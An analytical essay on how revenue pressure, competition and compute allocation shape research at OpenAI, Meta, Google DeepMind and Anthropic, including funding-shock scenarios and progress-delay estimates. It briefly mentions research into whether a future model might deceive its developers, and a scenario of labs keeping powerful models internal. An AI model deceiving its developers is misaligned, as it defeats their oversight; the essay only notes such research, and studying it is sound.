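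Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, disputed this, saying that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment. The $10.59 billion is consistent with his claim only if most of it counts as foundational, which outsiders can't check. Tworek's case is also partly a scientific disagreement. A laboratory with no customers would still have had to choose between his idea and Pachocki's. Serving customers made the choice harder by using more than a third of the compute, and it probably also favored work on a better language model, which can go on sale within months.

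Meta made more drastic changes. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. Many were at FAIR, Yann LeCun's research laboratory, while Meta spared the new group building its next large models. LeCun announced his departure the following month. He believes language models are a dead end on the way to human-like intelligence, and he founded a company to pursue a different design.

Meta had plenty of money. It made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025 and had reportedly offered individual researchers more than $100 million. But its Llama 4 models had disappointed users that April, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted to catch up. The researchers who left took their ideas elsewhere, and LeCun's company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Meta lost that work permanently, but the interruption to the field as a whole may have lasted less than a year.

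Google DeepMind has changed more gradually. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had begun to hold back generative AI papers it considered strategically important for six months. One person told the newspaper that projects to improve Gemini increasingly came first when teams competed for data and compute. Google had plenty of money, so again the cause was competition. The six-month rule delayed publication, not the research itself, though it slowed anyone outside Google who would have built on the papers. Google DeepMind kept publishing ambitious work with no obvious link to Gemini's sales, including a model that generates interactive virtual worlds.

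In these episodes, competition contributed more to the change than a shortage of cash did, and the two richest companies made cuts or imposed restrictions that look much like OpenAI's. A developer with a guaranteed income would not need to sell products but would still want to keep up with its rivals.

### Discoveries during heavy losses

OpenAI published its most impressive scientific results at about the time of its largest losses. It released two computer-checked proofs on 26 October 2026, less than four weeks after the end of a quarter in which it lost about $13.5 billion. One proof established that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other settled the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves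 can focus.

Neither proof will earn OpenAI much, so the company evidently still had compute and people for work no customer had ordered. But the proofs came from the same line of research as its products, since a model that can reason through a long proof can also work through a large program. They are good evidence that commercial pressure has not stopped progress on reasoning models, but they provide little evidence about its effect on ideas such as Tworek's.

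Selling to programmers has an extra advantage for a developer, because the improvements it makes for those customers also help its own researchers, who are programmers too, build the next model. In an essay that Fortune (2026) summarised, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that each engineer ships roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

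Producing eight times as much code speeds up research by much less than eight times. Suppose a researcher spends 30% of a project writing code and now does that part eight times faster. The whole project goes only about 36% faster, because the other 70% takes as long as before. Much of that 70% is spent waiting for experiments, which need compute. Still, Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators saw Anthropic's pace double. If they are right, the gains extend well beyond writing code.

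When a company's product strategy is to automate AI research, the need for revenue speeds that research up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides its history into stages, from people writing code by hand to today's agents, which run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It calls the next stage "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making this stage the core of its plan.

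### Research that customers don't pay for

Commercial pressure therefore affects three kinds of research differently. It brings more money to work that will improve the next model within a year or so, such as research on reasoning, coding and cheaper serving. Azhar found that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, so a company that neglected this work would soon lose revenue.

Long-range ideas do worse inside the leading developers, but not necessarily overall. They are cheap to start work on, and in 2026 investors gave researchers who left to pursue them a billion dollars or more at a time. An idea could still stall later if proving its value takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute and the only companies with that much have already committed it to something else.

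Only some safety research has a market. Researchers interested in safety helped develop the method of training models on human judgements of their answers, which made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use. Business customers also pay for models that follow instructions reliably. But they have little reason to pay for a study of whether some future, much more capable model might deceive its developers.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was meant to do research of that kind. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ten months later both of the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and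 had never provided the 20%.

This is the clearest case of research losing out to products. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, would have been a minor expense. A shortage of money therefore can't explain why the team didn't get it. OpenAI was short of chips at the time, and its managers assigned them to other work.

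Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, which makes it legally freer than most companies to fund work that earns nothing. Its founders, who run it, also received a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, according to its prospectus. Outside shareholders therefore can't force them to cut safety research, and this may also soften the decline in ambition that other companies have shown after an IPO. But the founders still have to compete. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would pay for safety, and notes that Anthropic does not intend to slow development unless the whole industry does.

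### Could a leader keep its best model to itself?

Developers already hold models back for months. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved enough problems to earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. The next month Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models than it was offering but lacked the capacity to serve them. In November 2026, according to Linford, an outside research system used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove, within three days, a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008.

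Anthropic also held back a model for safety reasons in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. On 9 June it put a model of the same class on general sale with extra safeguards. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter, so the delay of about two months did it no visible harm. Its other models were still selling well, and no rival was clearly ahead.

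A longer delay would cost much more. If Anthropic released nothing new for a year and its quarterly revenue fell by half from the third quarter's $17 billion, it would lose $5–7 billion of gross profit a quarter. That range is based on Parekh's figures for its gross margin, which are about 85%, or in the low 60s counting free users and cloud partners' fees. Anthropic could survive that loss for more than two years on the money it has, even without cancelling any compute.

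Anthropic would gain little research compute by giving up half its paying customers. Serving all of them takes at most 27% of its compute, so losing half would free at most 13%. If free users' share stayed the same, research compute could grow by about 18%. But Anthropic would lose much of the revenue that now pays for its research, and it would fall behind in compute the following year.

Keeping a model secret might be worth the lost revenue if the model greatly accelerated research. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading developer keeps a powerful model for its own researchers and pulls further ahead. But a developer can use its best model internally and also sell it. Withholding the model only frees the compute that customers would have used and stops rivals from using the model in their research or training their own models on its answers. Denying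 rivals the model could be a large benefit, but it would last only until one of them built something similar, which has recently taken months.

Keeping a model private could also lower a developer's share price. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*). Its founders could ignore a fall in that price when they vote, but its researchers also hold shares, and some would ask for cash or leave. Google is better placed to keep a model private because search advertising would continue to pay for its research, though it would still have to explain to customers why Gemini had stopped improving.

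### If the funding fell

A sudden loss of funding would probably affect research in two stages. At first, developers could save money only on staff, bonuses and short-term rentals. Most of Anthropic's compute is under contract 12 to 18 months ahead, as Parekh reports, and other developers also order early, so capacity already ordered would keep arriving for a year or more, as long as they could pay for it.

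After that, research would suffer more than the rest of the company. Suppose the developer with 100 units of compute had planned to have 300 next year, with 120 for serving customers and 180 for research, but investors pull out and it can afford only 150. If customers still want 120 units, serving them all leaves 30 for research. Total compute would then be half of what was planned, but research would have only a sixth of its planned compute and half of what it has now. The developer could turn away half its customers and keep 90 units for research, but customers are now its main source of money. Customers whose revenue enlarges the research budget in good times would therefore compete with researchers for compute in a funding crisis.

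*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. They measure progress by the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that a model can complete with a given reliability. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and researchers need compute for experiments to improve the algorithms. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that the two growth rates, measured in doublings a year, are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

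OpenAI projects that compute will grow more slowly later in the decade. Under those projections, the model estimates that an AI system able to do a month-long task with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. Forecasts that extend the trend therefore assume, often implicitly, that someone will keep paying for ever more compute.

A simpler calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. Compute at a leading developer normally quadruples, or doubles twice, each year. A shock slows this growth for two years, and then it returns to normal. The middle column uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that all progress slows in proportion to compute growth. The last column instead assumes that half of normal progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers keep finding at the same rate.

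| Growth in compute during the shock | Delay if all progress slows | Delay if algorithms improve as before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles each year | 1 year | 6 months |
| Grows 40% a year | 18 months | 9 months |
| Does not grow | 2 years | 1 year |

The second row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing, since a dollar buys perhaps 30–40% more computing power each year. On these assumptions, even a severe two-year slump would only delay progress, by nine months to two years. The delay could be longer if developers also moved compute from research to serving customers.

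Anthropic is counting on AI to speed up research enough to make up for scarce compute, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether more researchers, human or artificial, can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers from two reasonable methods. Extra researchers could largely replace compute when the estimate counted all research compute alike, but could hardly replace it when the estimate assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Their data end before AI agents wrote most of a developer's code.

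A funding shock to one developer would slow AI research less than a shock to all of them. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly two to three million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If investors abandoned only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta could rent many of those chips and hire many of its researchers. Research would pause, perhaps for some months, while people changed jobs and suppliers found new customers. If investors lost faith in every developer at once, chipmakers would build fewer chips, and nobody could quickly make up the difference.
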